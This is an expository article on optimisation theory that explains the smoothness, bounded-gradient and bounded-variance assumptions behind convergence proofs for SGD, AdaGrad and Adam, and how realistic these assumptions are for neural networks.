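# Gradient bounds and L-smoothness assumptions in deep learning convergence theory, and how realistic they are for neural networks

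## What do convergence theorems assume, and where does each assumption enter?

Training a neural network means minimising a loss function, which measures how badly the network performs on the training data for a given setting of its adjustable numbers, called parameters. An optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or Adam changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Convergence theory is the part of mathematical optimisation concerned with whether such a procedure converges and how many steps it takes.

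The field dates from 1951, when Robbins and Monro analysed a method that follows noisy gradients. Much of the later work assumed a convex loss, on which every local minimum is also a global one, but neural network losses are not convex. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) proved a guarantee for SGD on nonconvex functions that holds after a finite number of steps, and many theorems about deep learning optimisers now follow the same pattern. They commonly assume three conditions: the gradient must not change too fast (L-smoothness), it must not grow too large (bounded gradients), and its random estimates must not vary too much (bounded variance). A network that violates a condition may still train well, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

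### The loss, its gradients and the update rules

Write x for the vector of all d parameters and z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples. The loss is the average

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, zᵢ),

where f(x, zᵢ) compares the network's output on example i with the right answer. Since the data stay fixed during training, f depends on the parameters alone. Its gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian ∇²f(x), the matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss, that is, how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the current parameters is the sharpness.

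Computing the full gradient takes a pass over all n examples, so practitioners usually compute a stochastic gradient g, the average gradient over a small random batch. If every example has the same chance of entering the batch, g is an unbiased estimate, meaning its average over all possible batches equals ∇f(x).

Gradient descent steps against the full gradient, and SGD puts the stochastic gradient in its place:

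xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ)  (gradient descent)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ  (SGD)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. AdaGrad, which dates from 2010 and 2011, gives each coordinate its own effective step size. For coordinate i it keeps a running total of squared gradients, vₜ,ᵢ = vₜ₋₁,ᵢ + gₜ,ᵢ², and then updates

xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = xₜ,ᵢ − η gₜ,ᵢ / (√vₜ,ᵢ + δ),

with a small constant δ that prevents division by zero. Coordinates with a history of large gradients therefore take shorter steps. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, also gives a scalar form, in which all coordinates share one step size that shrinks as the squared norms of past gradients add up.

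Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, replaces the running total with a fading average and smooths the gradient in the same way. Coordinate by coordinate,

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ  and  vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + δ).

Here m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ), with steps counted from t = 1. The denominators correct for both averages starting at zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Adam's divisor shrinks again once large gradients are far enough in the past, whereas AdaGrad's can only grow.

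### Why the guarantee is only a stationary point

All four methods use only the slope at the current point. Gradient descent stops at any stationary point, where the gradient is zero, whether that point is the global minimum, a poor local minimum or a saddle. Weissmann concludes that without some structure such as convexity, one can hope only for convergence to stationary points. Saddles are less of a concern than poor local minima because, under suitable regularity conditions and with a small enough constant step size, gradient descent from a random start avoids strict saddle points (those where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue) with probability one. However, that result doesn't limit how long gradient descent takes to escape them.

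Results described as "converging to a stationary point" often prove less than that. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, observes that the classical statement, "every limit point is a stationary point", allows a sequence to have several limit points or none. For example, gradient descent has no limit point on f(x) = log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which decreases everywhere, so x goes to infinity and the gradient goes to zero without ever reaching a stationary point. Convergence of the loss values is an even weaker claim, because any decreasing sequence that is bounded below converges, possibly to a bad value.

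Nonconvex theorems therefore bound the gradient norm. They limit how many steps the method needs to find an ε-stationary point, a point where ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε. The loss there may be far above its minimum.

### The three assumptions

L-smoothness, also known as the Lipschitz gradient condition, requires a constant L such that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Under L-smoothness, moving the parameters a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. For a twice differentiable loss, this is equivalent to the Hessian norm being at most L everywhere, so L limits the size of the curvature, positive or negative, in every direction.

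Bounded gradients require a constant G with

‖g(x)‖ ≤ G for every x and every batch,

or, in the per-coordinate version, |gᵢ(x)| ≤ G∞ for every coordinate i. The loss is nowhere steeper than the constant allows. The two versions differ a good deal in a large model, since a per-coordinate limit of G∞ permits a Euclidean norm as large as √d·G∞, and for a billion parameters √d is about 31,600. Some theorems ask only for the average version, E‖g(x)‖² ≤ G².

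Bounded variance requires a constant σ² with

E‖g(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ² for every x.

The average E is over the random choice of batch. The root-mean-square distance between the stochastic gradient and the full gradient is at most σ for all parameter values.

Neither smoothness nor bounded gradients implies the other. The function 50x² is smooth with L = 100, but its gradient, 100x, is unbounded. The function |x| has slopes no steeper than 1, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so no L exists. Bounded gradients do imply bounded variance, with σ = G, because the mean squared distance of a random vector from its mean never exceeds its mean squared length. The converse is false, so a theorem that requires only bounded variance covers more functions than one that requires bounded gradients.

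### From smoothness to a safe step size

Smoothness enters almost every proof through one inequality, the descent lemma. Start at x and move by a vector s. The change in loss is the slope along the path, added up:

f(x + s) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + us)·s du.

Split the gradient inside the integral into its value at the starting point and the change since then. The first part contributes ∇f(x)·s. By L-smoothness the second part is at most Lu‖s‖ in norm after a fraction u of the path, so it contributes at most ∫₀¹ Lu‖s‖² du = (L/2)‖s‖². Hence

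f(x + s) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·s + (L/2)‖s‖².

The loss can rise above its tangent plane, but no faster than a parabola of curvature L. For a gradient descent step, s = −η∇f(x), and the lemma becomes

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖².

The bracket is positive exactly when η < 2/L, and the loss then falls wherever the gradient is not zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(xₜ)‖²/(2L). Summing the decreases over T steps with η = 1/L bounds the average squared gradient norm by 2LΔ/T, where the initial loss gap Δ is the starting loss minus its lower bound f⋆. Gradient descent thus needs at most 2LΔ/ε² steps to reach an ε-stationary point. Ghadimi and Lan credit Cartis and colleagues with proving that no analysis of gradient descent can improve the order of this bound.

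A one-dimensional example shows why the step size η must stay below 2/L. The function f(x) = 50x² has gradient 100x and L = 100, so 2/L = 0.02. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η. At η = 0.019 the multiplier is −0.9, so x overshoots the minimum at every step but gets closer to it. At η = 0.021 the multiplier is −1.1, and x moves farther away with each overshoot. Starting from x = 1, where the loss is 50, fifty steps reduce the loss to about 0.0013 at η = 0.019 and raise it to about 689,000 at η = 0.021. At η = 0.02, x alternates between 1 and −1 indefinitely, and at η = 1/L = 0.01 it reaches the minimum in one step.

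With many parameters, gradient descent on a quadratic loss behaves this way separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with multiplier 1 − ηλ for eigenvalue λ. One steep direction is enough to make the whole run diverge, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size. On a loss whose curvature varies, the condition η < 2/L is still sufficient but no longer necessary, because L is the largest curvature anywhere, and a run that never goes near the region where it occurs could use larger steps.

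### The SGD bound, line by line

For SGD, the same argument must also account for gradient noise. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) proves a general version. The table below follows the simplest case, with unbiased gradients and a constant step size. In lines 2 to 4, E is the average over the random choice of batch at step t. In line 5, it is the average over the random choices of all batches in the run.

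| Line | Inequality | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η∇f(xₜ)·gₜ + (Lη²/2)‖gₜ‖² | L-smoothness, through the descent lemma |
| 2 | E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − η‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + (Lη²/2)E‖gₜ‖² | unbiased gradients |
| 3 | E‖gₜ‖² ≤ ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + σ² | bounded variance |
| 4 | E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (η/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² + Lη²σ²/2 | lines 2 and 3, with η ≤ 1/L |
| 5 | (η/2) Σₜ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ Δ + TLη²σ²/2 | sum over T steps; the loss never falls below f⋆ |

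Dividing line 5 by ηT/2 gives the result:

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

The first term is the cost of starting far from the bottom, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. The second is a noise floor that no amount of further training removes while η stays fixed. A smaller step size lowers the floor and slows the descent. The two terms are equal at η = √(2Δ/(Lσ²T)), which respects η ≤ 1/L once T ≥ 2LΔ/σ², and the bound then becomes

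2σ√(2LΔ/T).

This is the 1/√T rate. Suppose L = 100, Δ = 2 and σ = 1. For T = 10,000 steps, the balanced step size is 0.002, each term contributes 0.2, and the average squared gradient norm is at most 0.4. Halving the gradient norm divides its square by four, which takes sixteen times as many steps. To reach a gradient norm of ε, SGD needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for gradient descent, although each SGD step takes far less computation.

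The bound applies to the average squared gradient norm over the run, and the final parameters may do worse. Ghadimi and Lan get a guarantee for a single point by returning a randomly chosen iterate. With a constant step size the choice is uniform, so the expected squared gradient norm at that iterate equals the average. Returning the iterate with the smallest gradient norm would be more natural, but it would require the full gradient norms, which SGD never computes. The expectation is also over many hypothetical training runs. For a single run, Markov's inequality gives only a loose guarantee. In the example, the squared norm at the random iterate is below 4 with probability at least 90%.

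The choice of η depends on L, which nobody training a large network knows exactly. Ghadimi and Lan show that overestimating L by a factor of up to √T preserves the 1/√T rate, whereas an underestimate can push η past the safe limit, where the guarantee no longer holds. A batch of B independent examples divides the variance σ² by B, but Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal point out that L still limits the step size, so a batch B times larger does not always permit a step B times longer.

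### Where bounded gradients come in

The SGD proof does not assume a bound on the size of the full gradient. The term ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² appears in line 3 with a plus sign, but it has a factor of η², and for η ≤ 1/L the decrease in line 2 outweighs it. This cancellation depends on smoothness, and without smoothness the proof needs another way to control the squared length of a step.

Nonsmooth convex problems show the alternative. Their proofs track the distance to a minimiser x⋆ in place of the loss:

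‖xₜ₊₁ − x⋆‖² = ‖xₜ − x⋆‖² − 2ηgₜ·(xₜ − x⋆) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Convexity makes the middle term, on average, at least as negative as −2η times the loss gap f(xₜ) − f⋆. Nothing offsets the last term, so the proof assumes E‖gₜ‖² ≤ G² to bound that term by η²G². If the run starts at distance R from x⋆, summing over T steps bounds the average loss gap by R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, and choosing η = R/(G√T) makes this bound RG/√T. The proof does not assume L-smoothness, so the gradient may be discontinuous. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) collects short proofs for smooth and nonsmooth problems of this sort. The argument above requires convexity, which neural network losses lack.

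AdaGrad and Adam add another difficulty because they divide by a quantity computed from the gradients. This divisor depends on the same random batch as the numerator, so averaging over random batches no longer yields the full gradient, unlike in line 2. A very large past gradient can also shrink the effective step size to nearly zero. If |gᵢ| ≤ G∞ for every coordinate, then Adam's √v̂ₜ is at most G∞ and the effective step size is at least η/(G∞ + δ) in every coordinate. Many proofs assume bounded gradients to get this lower bound, though newer ones do not need the assumption.

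AdaGrad's classical guarantee relies on convexity, as *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) notes. For nonconvex losses, *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) lists smoothness and a variance bound among the assumptions for both AdaGrad and Adam, with a rate slower than SGD's by a logarithmic factor. In *LongTails* (2026), Tyurin, Pham and colleagues had AI agents search for optimisation methods and proofs, and checked the proofs with the Lean 4 proof assistant. Their Adam theorem covers noise for which only the α-th moment is finite, for some α between 1 and 2. When α = 2, this assumption bounds the noise variance in each coordinate, and the theorem recovers SGD's 1/ε⁴ rate.

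| Method and loss | Assumptions on the loss | Assumptions on the gradients | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, nonconvex | L-smooth, has a lower bound | exact | squared gradient norm of order 1/T |
| SGD, nonconvex (Ghadimi and Lan) | L-smooth, has a lower bound | unbiased, variance at most σ² | squared gradient norm of order 1/√T |
| SGD, nonsmooth convex | convex, minimiser at distance R | unbiased, E‖g‖² ≤ G² | loss gap at most RG/√T |
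| AdaGrad, nonconvex (Wang and Choromanska) | L-smooth | bounded variance; many proofs add bounded gradients | squared gradient norm of order (ln T)/√T |
| Adam, nonconvex (Wang and Choromanska) | L-smooth | bounded variance; many proofs add bounded gradients | squared gradient norm of order (ln T)/√T |
| Adam, nonconvex (Tyurin and colleagues) | L-smooth | α-th moment of the noise bounded per coordinate, 1 < α ≤ 2 | gradient norm at most ε after order ε^(−2−α/(α−1)) stochastic gradients |

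### Everywhere, or only along the trajectory

L-smoothness is defined "for all x and y", so it covers every setting of the parameters, including ones no training run would visit. Tyurin and colleagues formalize the condition in Lean for convex problems, quantifying over every pair of points in the space. Noise conditions are often milder. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal assume the Lipschitz inequality on the whole space but bound the variance only at the iterates, the points the algorithm visits.

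The proof needs even less, only a curvature limit along the segments that join successive iterates, because line 1 of the SGD table applies the descent lemma between xₜ and xₜ₊₁. But the trajectory isn't known in advance. It depends on η, the safe choice of η depends on L, and a local L depends on the trajectory.

The function f(x) = x⁴ shows the circularity. Its second derivative, 12x², grows without limit, so it has no global L. Between −1 and 1, however, the curvature is at most 12, so any step size η below 2/12 ≈ 0.167 is safe when gradient descent starts in that interval. With η = 0.1, gradient descent moves from x = 1 to 0.6 and then continues towards zero. From x = 10, the same step size takes it to −390, and the next step takes it much farther from zero.

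For gradient descent, it is enough to bound the curvature on the set of points whose loss is at most the starting loss, because with a suitable step size the loss falls at every step and the parameters never leave that set. SGD has no such guarantee, since a single batch can raise the loss and move the parameters outside the set. Sun sees no simple rigorous fix for neural networks, and instead offers practitioners a conditional statement that gradient descent with a proper constant step size converges if all the iterates stay bounded. Whether they stay bounded still has to be proved or observed in experiments.

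The gap between the two kinds of assumption also determines what an experiment can establish. Tran and colleagues argue for measuring the quantities that a proof uses, at the iterates of a real run. To gauge smoothness, they take two parameter settings, such as successive iterates, and divide the size of the change in one batch's gradient by the distance between the settings. If the loss on each batch is L-smooth, this ratio cannot exceed L, so a single larger value refutes that claim. Small values throughout a run are weaker evidence, because they can also occur when the gradient has no global Lipschitz constant, as in the run on x⁴ from x = 1. They may still be all that the proof needs for that run.

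## Which guarantees for Adam and AdaGrad need bounded gradients, and are gradients bounded?

The convergence theorem in *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) assumes bounded gradients, and most proofs for Adam kept this assumption until about 2022. Neural network losses don't satisfy it over the whole parameter space. Newer theorems replace it with other conditions.

### Adam's original theorem

Kingma and Ba worked in online convex optimisation. In this setting the algorithm chooses parameters xₜ, and only then does a convex loss fₜ arrive, which may differ from all earlier ones. The measure of success is the regret,

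R(T) = Σₜ [fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x⋆)],

which compares the algorithm's total loss with that of the best fixed choice x⋆ in hindsight. If R(T)/T goes to zero, the algorithm does as well on average as x⋆. Training on random batches is the special case in which fₜ is the loss on batch t.

Their Theorem 4.1 makes these assumptions:

- For every x in ℝᵈ and every t, the gradient norm is at most G and each coordinate of the gradient is at most G∞ in size.
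- Any two iterates lie within distance D of each other and differ by at most D∞ in each coordinate.
- The settings satisfy β₁²/√β₂ < 1, the step size at step t is η/√t, and β₁ decays as β₁λᵗ⁻¹ for some λ between 0 and 1.

With γ = β₁²/√β₂, and with ‖g₁:ₜ,ᵢ‖ for the square root of the summed squares of gradient coordinate i up to step t, the claimed guarantee is

R(T) ≤ D²/(2η(1−β₁)) · Σᵢ √(T v̂_T,ᵢ) + η(1+β₁)G∞/((1−β₁)√(1−β₂)(1−γ)²) · Σᵢ ‖g₁:_T,ᵢ‖ + dD∞²G∞√(1−β₂)/(2η(1−β₁)(1−λ)²).

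The per-coordinate bound limits each of the two sums to dG∞√T, so the regret is of order √T and the average regret is of order 1/√T.

The assumption about distances concerns Adam's own behaviour, which a convergence proof would normally have to establish. The gradient assumption fails even for one of Kingma and Ba's own convex experiments, logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The penalty adds a multiple of ‖x‖² to the loss, and its gradient grows in proportion to x, so no constant G bounds the gradient at every x.

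### A convex problem on which Adam fails

The theorem is false. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) found an error in its proof and constructed a problem that meets its conditions but on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. The problem has one parameter x, restricted to [−1, 1]. The loss is Cx at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, for a constant C > 2, and −x at all other steps. Gradients never exceed C in magnitude. Any three consecutive losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1.

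Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3 this makes β₂ = 0.1. With a constant step size η, Adam's average of squared gradients v soon settles into a cycle:

| Gradient | v after the gradient arrives | Move in x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05η |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76η |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97η |

The large gradient increases the divisor applied to it, so it moves x barely farther than a small one does. Its contribution to v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive. Adam therefore moves x by +0.68η every three steps until it reaches x = 1, the worst point in the interval. Plain gradient descent would move x by −η over the same three steps. Reddi and colleagues prove that Adam's regret grows by at least 2C − 4 per cycle, which is 2 here, so the average regret never falls to zero.

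The mistake in the original proof concerns this forgetting. The proof tracks the squared distance to x⋆, weighting each coordinate by √vₜ/ηₜ, the inverse of its effective step size. Adding up the steps leaves terms of the form

(√vₜ/ηₜ − √vₜ₋₁/ηₜ₋₁)(xₜ − x⋆)².

If every bracket is nonnegative, we can replace each squared distance with its upper bound D∞², and the sum of the brackets telescopes to the last weight. The brackets are never negative for SGD with a decaying step size or for AdaGrad, whose effective step sizes never increase. In Adam, vₜ can decrease enough to make a bracket negative, which makes the replacement invalid.

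Adam can fail at the usual β₂ of 0.999 as well as at 0.1. Reddi and colleagues prove that for every fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam doesn't converge to the minimum, and that this also happens with random gradients. In a simulation with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the gradient was 1010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. The mean gradient is +0.2, so the minimum is at −1, but Adam went to +1.

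They also proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far. In the example with C = 3, AMSGrad would move by about −0.35η per cycle, in the right direction. To prove that its regret is of order √T, they still assume bounded gradients and a bounded domain.

### How a bound on each coordinate enters the rate

For nonconvex losses, Défossez, Bottou and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad*, assume that f is L-smooth and has a lower bound, and that every coordinate of every stochastic gradient is at most G∞ in size. (Their version of the bound includes a small allowance for δ, which they place inside the square root.)

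Take AdaGrad first, where v is the running total of squared gradients. The descent lemma gives an expected decrease of η times the average of ∇ᵢf · gᵢ/√(δ + vᵢ), summed over the coordinates. Because numerator and divisor share a batch, Défossez and colleagues replace the newest squared gradient inside vᵢ by its expected value and call the result ṽᵢ. They show that

E[∇ᵢf · gᵢ/√(δ + vᵢ)] ≥ (∇ᵢf)²/(2√(δ + ṽᵢ)) − 2G∞ E[gᵢ²/(δ + vᵢ)].

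The first term on the right measures progress in gradients divided by √(δ + ṽᵢ), so a very large divisor could make it negligible. The per-coordinate gradient bound prevents this by limiting the divisor. For AdaGrad, the divisor is at most G∞√t after t steps, so the progress over all coordinates is at least η‖∇f‖²/(2G∞√t). For Adam, it is at most G∞ regardless of t, so the progress is at least η‖∇f‖²/(2G∞).

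The error terms gᵢ²/(δ + vᵢ) remain. Each gradient in the numerator also sits in the divisor, so in AdaGrad their sum over T steps grows only like a logarithm. With the initial loss gap Δ, the result for AdaGrad without momentum is

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2G∞Δ/(η√T) + (4dG∞² + ηdG∞L) · ln(1 + TG∞²/δ)/√T.

Adam has a bound of the same order if the step size is proportional to 1/√T and β₂ = 1 − 1/T.

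The theorem's bound contains G∞² multiplied by d, the number of parameters. Bounded gradients already imply ‖∇f‖² ≤ dG∞², so the theorem can improve on this only once √T exceeds four times the logarithm. For G∞ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, that takes about 12,000 steps. A bound on the expected squared gradient would also suffice, but Défossez and colleagues note that it gives a weaker guarantee.

Défossez and colleagues compared their rates with experiments. On a six-parameter toy problem, the squared gradient norm scaled as (1 − β₂)^0.56, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled images, improved far less as β₂ increased, and training became unstable at large step sizes, which the theorem does not predict. They think this is probably because deep networks violate the bounded-gradient assumption.

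### Losses with unbounded gradients

Least-squares linear regression does not have bounded gradients. For one example with input z and target y, the loss ½(x·z − y)² has gradient (x·z − y)z, which grows without limit as the weights x move away from the solutions. In logistic regression without a penalty, however, the gradient on an example is never longer than z.

A strongly convex function has curvature of at least some μ > 0 in every direction, which implies ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ μ‖x − x⋆‖, where x⋆ is the minimiser. If the gradient norm at x is at most G, then x must lie within G/μ of x⋆. So no strongly convex function has bounded gradients on all of ℝᵈ, and no function satisfies the conditions of a theorem that assumes both on that domain.

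The problem is worse in neural networks because the weights of different layers are multiplied together. Kovalev (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Smooth Convex Optimization with Unbounded Gradients*, observes that even two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for input u, may have unbounded gradients. For example, a network with one hidden unit, weights w and a, and input 1 has output a·max(0, w). With target 0 and squared loss, f = ½(aw)² for positive w, and the derivative with respect to a is aw². When a = w = t, this derivative is t³, which grows without bound as t increases.

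Switching to the logistic loss does not bound the gradient either. The slope of log(1 + e^(−aw)) with respect to the output aw is at most 1 in size, but the derivative with respect to a is that slope times w. At a = −t and w = t for large t, where the network is confidently wrong, this derivative is close to t in size.

### Bounded domains, clipping and bounded steps

One way to justify the assumption is to keep the parameters in a bounded region, as Reddi and colleagues do by projecting each iterate back into it. The network above has bounded gradients on such a region, but the bound may be enormous. In a chain of k such units with every weight equal to t, the derivative of the squared loss with respect to one weight is t²ᵏ⁻¹. If weights can reach 10, this derivative can reach 1,000 with two units and 10¹⁹ with ten.

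Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold, which bounds the gradients used in the update but also biases them. Proofs that rely on unbiased gradients then no longer apply. In the simulation by Reddi and colleagues, clipping at 10 would turn the rare gradient of 1010 into 10 and change the mean from +0.2 to −9.8, so even SGD would move in the wrong direction.

Adam also limits the size of its steps. Kingma and Ba estimate that a coordinate changes by roughly η or less per step, or by about 3.2η at the default settings if all its earlier gradients were zero. At those settings, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit of about 7.3η for any history of gradients, so no single gradient, however large, can move the parameters far.

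This protects Adam from steps that are too long, but the proofs use bounded gradients to rule out steps that are too short. Suppose the squared gradients in some coordinate are usually about 1, and then a single gradient of 1,000 arrives. With β₂ = 0.999, v jumps to about 1,000 and the effective step size falls by a factor of about 32. The spike's contribution to v takes about 6,900 steps to decay to about 1.

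### Proofs without the assumption

Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing β₁ and β₂, so their counterexamples do not rule out a positive result for Adam when the parameters are tuned to a given problem, as they are in practice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied this case in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), for a loss that is a sum over a fixed number N of batches. They assume that the loss on each batch is L-smooth, and they let the gradient noise grow with the full gradient. Their theorem requires β₁ < √β₂ and a β₂ above a threshold that depends on N.

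They also dropped the bounded-gradient assumption because it would rule out divergence in advance. They prove that Adam with small β₂ can diverge to infinity on some function, and they observe numerically that its gradients can diverge too.

Their guarantee is only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of the stationary points, whose size depends on the noise that remains where the full gradient is zero. Adam reaches the stationary points themselves under the strong growth condition, which requires every batch gradient to vanish wherever the full gradient does. The guarantee also requires β₂ to be very close to 1. Using measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1 − β₂ must be of order 1/N³. For N = 1,000 batches, that is about 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants, while the default is 10⁻³.

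Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin (2023), in *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions*, turned the bound from an assumption into a conclusion. Their idea is easiest to see for an L-smooth loss. By the descent lemma, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), and it cannot lower it by more than the gap f(x) − f⋆. Hence

‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − f⋆).

With L = 100 and a loss gap of 2, the gradient norm is at most 20. The gradient stays bounded as long as the loss stays low, even if it is unbounded where the loss is high. Li and colleagues prove a similar inequality for losses whose Hessian norm may grow like the gradient norm raised to any power below 2. (L₀, L₁)-smoothness is the case with power 1.

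It remains to show that the loss stays low. Bounded gradients make Adam converge, and convergence keeps the gradients bounded, so using each to prove the other would be circular. Li and colleagues avoid this by considering the first step at which the loss gap exceeds some large value F. The gradients are bounded up to that step, so the usual analysis applies and gives an upper bound on the loss gap at that step. For a suitable F, this bound is below F, which contradicts the choice of the step. With high probability, therefore, the gradient norm stays below a constant throughout the run, and Adam finds an ε-stationary point after order 1/ε⁴ stochastic gradients.

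The proof assumes that the noise has a fixed maximum size or is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Both assumptions are stronger than bounded variance, and Li and colleagues left open whether bounded variance is enough. Their theorem sets η and 1 − β₁ proportional to ε², whereas the default 1 − β₁ is 0.1. The number of steps in the theorem grows as 1/δ², which is 10¹⁶ for the usual δ = 10⁻⁸. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, however, raising δ to 0.01 made little difference.

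Jin, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients*, settled that open question in September 2026. They assume a limit on the second moment E‖g‖² alone, and let the limit grow with the loss gap and with the gradient (a form of the ABC condition). Their smoothness condition also allows curvature to grow with the gradient norm to any power below 2. For a run of T steps they set β₂ = 1 − 1/T and a step size proportional to 1/√T, and prove that with probability at least 1 − q

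(1/T) Σₜ ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² is at most of order d/√(qT) + d²/T,

up to logarithms of 1/q.

The proof starts from the logarithmic bound that Défossez and colleagues used for the sum of squared rescaled gradients. A very large gradient increases both the numerator and the divisor, so this sum grows slowly however large the gradients are. The slow growth keeps the trajectory in a region where the loss and curvature are moderate. Turning a bound on the rescaled gradients into a bound on the gradients themselves still requires an upper bound on the divisor, which holds only with some probability if the gradients aren't assumed to be bounded. Markov's inequality limits v to order 1/q, and taking the square root gives the factor 1/√q in the rate.

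Jin and colleagues show that this factor is unavoidable. Their one-dimensional example has an L-smooth loss and noise of variance 1. At each step, the noise equals +H or −H with probability q/T each, where H = √(T/(2q)), and is otherwise zero. With probability of order q, the run has exactly one spike, which is positive and occurs in the first half. It pushes x into a region where the gradient is (qT)^(−1/4) and raises v to order 1/q. Since β₂ = 1 − 1/T, the spike's contribution to v lasts until the end of the run, and the steps are too short for x to leave the region. As a result, the average squared gradient is at least 1/(4√(qT)) with probability at least q/4. For T = 10⁶ and q = 0.01, the spike has size 7,071 and the gradient in the region is 0.1.

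Raising the confidence from 90% to 99.9% therefore multiplies the bound by ten. According to Jin and colleagues, Hong and Lin (2024) obtained a bound that depends on q only through powers of log(1/q), under a condition that makes very large noise exponentially rare.

The settings in the theorem are far from practice. For a run of a million steps, β₂ is 0.999999. At the end of the run, the first squared gradient still has 37% of the last one's weight in v, so Adam with this setting behaves much like AdaGrad. The allowed step sizes contain a factor of 2⁻¹⁰⁰/d, though Jin and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants. They credit Faw and colleagues with a 2022 analysis of AdaGrad that allows unbounded gradients.

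### Why bounded gradients hide Adam's advantage

Removing the bounded-gradient assumption makes the theorems apply to more losses, but it does not by itself explain why anyone should prefer Adam. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SGD has the same 1/ε⁴ rate under even weaker conditions. Kovalev argues that no such explanation is possible when gradients are assumed to be bounded. SGD's RG/√T guarantee is already optimal, up to a constant, for nonsmooth convex losses with bounded gradients, and SGD with momentum is optimal for nonconvex ones. No analysis can therefore prove a better worst-case rate for Adam on these losses.

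His replacement limits the gradient by the height of the loss:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ M₀ + M₁(f(x) − f⋆).

With M₁ = 0 this is the old assumption. The function x²/2, whose gradient is unbounded, satisfies the new condition with M₀ = ½ and M₁ = 1, and so does e^|x| with M₀ = M₁ = 1. The condition therefore allows both the loss and its gradient to grow exponentially with the distance from the minimum.

Kovalev splits the stochastic gradient g into two parts. One has a mean squared length of at most G₀², and the other is never longer than G₁ times the loss gap. He assumes that the loss is convex with a minimiser within distance R of the starting point, and that RG₁ is at least 1. He compares three methods that use a single step size for all coordinates, including a clipped version of AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

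| Method | Steps to an expected loss gap of ε, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| SGD | exp(O(RG₁)) · RG₀/ε + (RG₀/ε)² |
| AdaGrad | exp(O(RG₁)) · RG₀/ε + (RG₀/ε)² |
| Clipped AdamW | (RG₁)⁴ + (RG₀/ε)² |

The term (RG₀/ε)² is the usual number of iterations under bounded gradients, and it appears in the bounds for all three methods. The bounds differ in the number of iterations needed to leave the steep region. For RG₁ = 20, the fourth power is 160,000, while e²⁰ is about 485 million, though the unknown constant in the exponent could change the second number a great deal. Kovalev also proves lower bounds with exponential factors for SGD with a constant step size and for AdaGrad, so the gap is not due to a weakness in his analysis.

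SGD needs a step size small enough for the steepest region and keeps it for the rest of the run. AdaGrad accumulates all past gradients in its divisor, so the huge early ones keep its later steps small. AdamW uses averages in which old gradients fade, so its steps lengthen again as the loss falls. When Kovalev replaces these with simple averages, his bound for the method has the exponential factor again.

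This same forgetting makes Adam fail in the example of Reddi and colleagues. Kovalev avoids that failure by making the averages decay slowly, at a rate that depends on RG₁ and, later in the run, also on ε. His algorithm also differs from the commonly used AdamW because one parameter sets both the decay of the two averages and the weight decay, and because clipping limits the length of the update. Together these changes keep the iterates within distance R of the origin, so the bounded domain follows from the algorithm if the user knows R.

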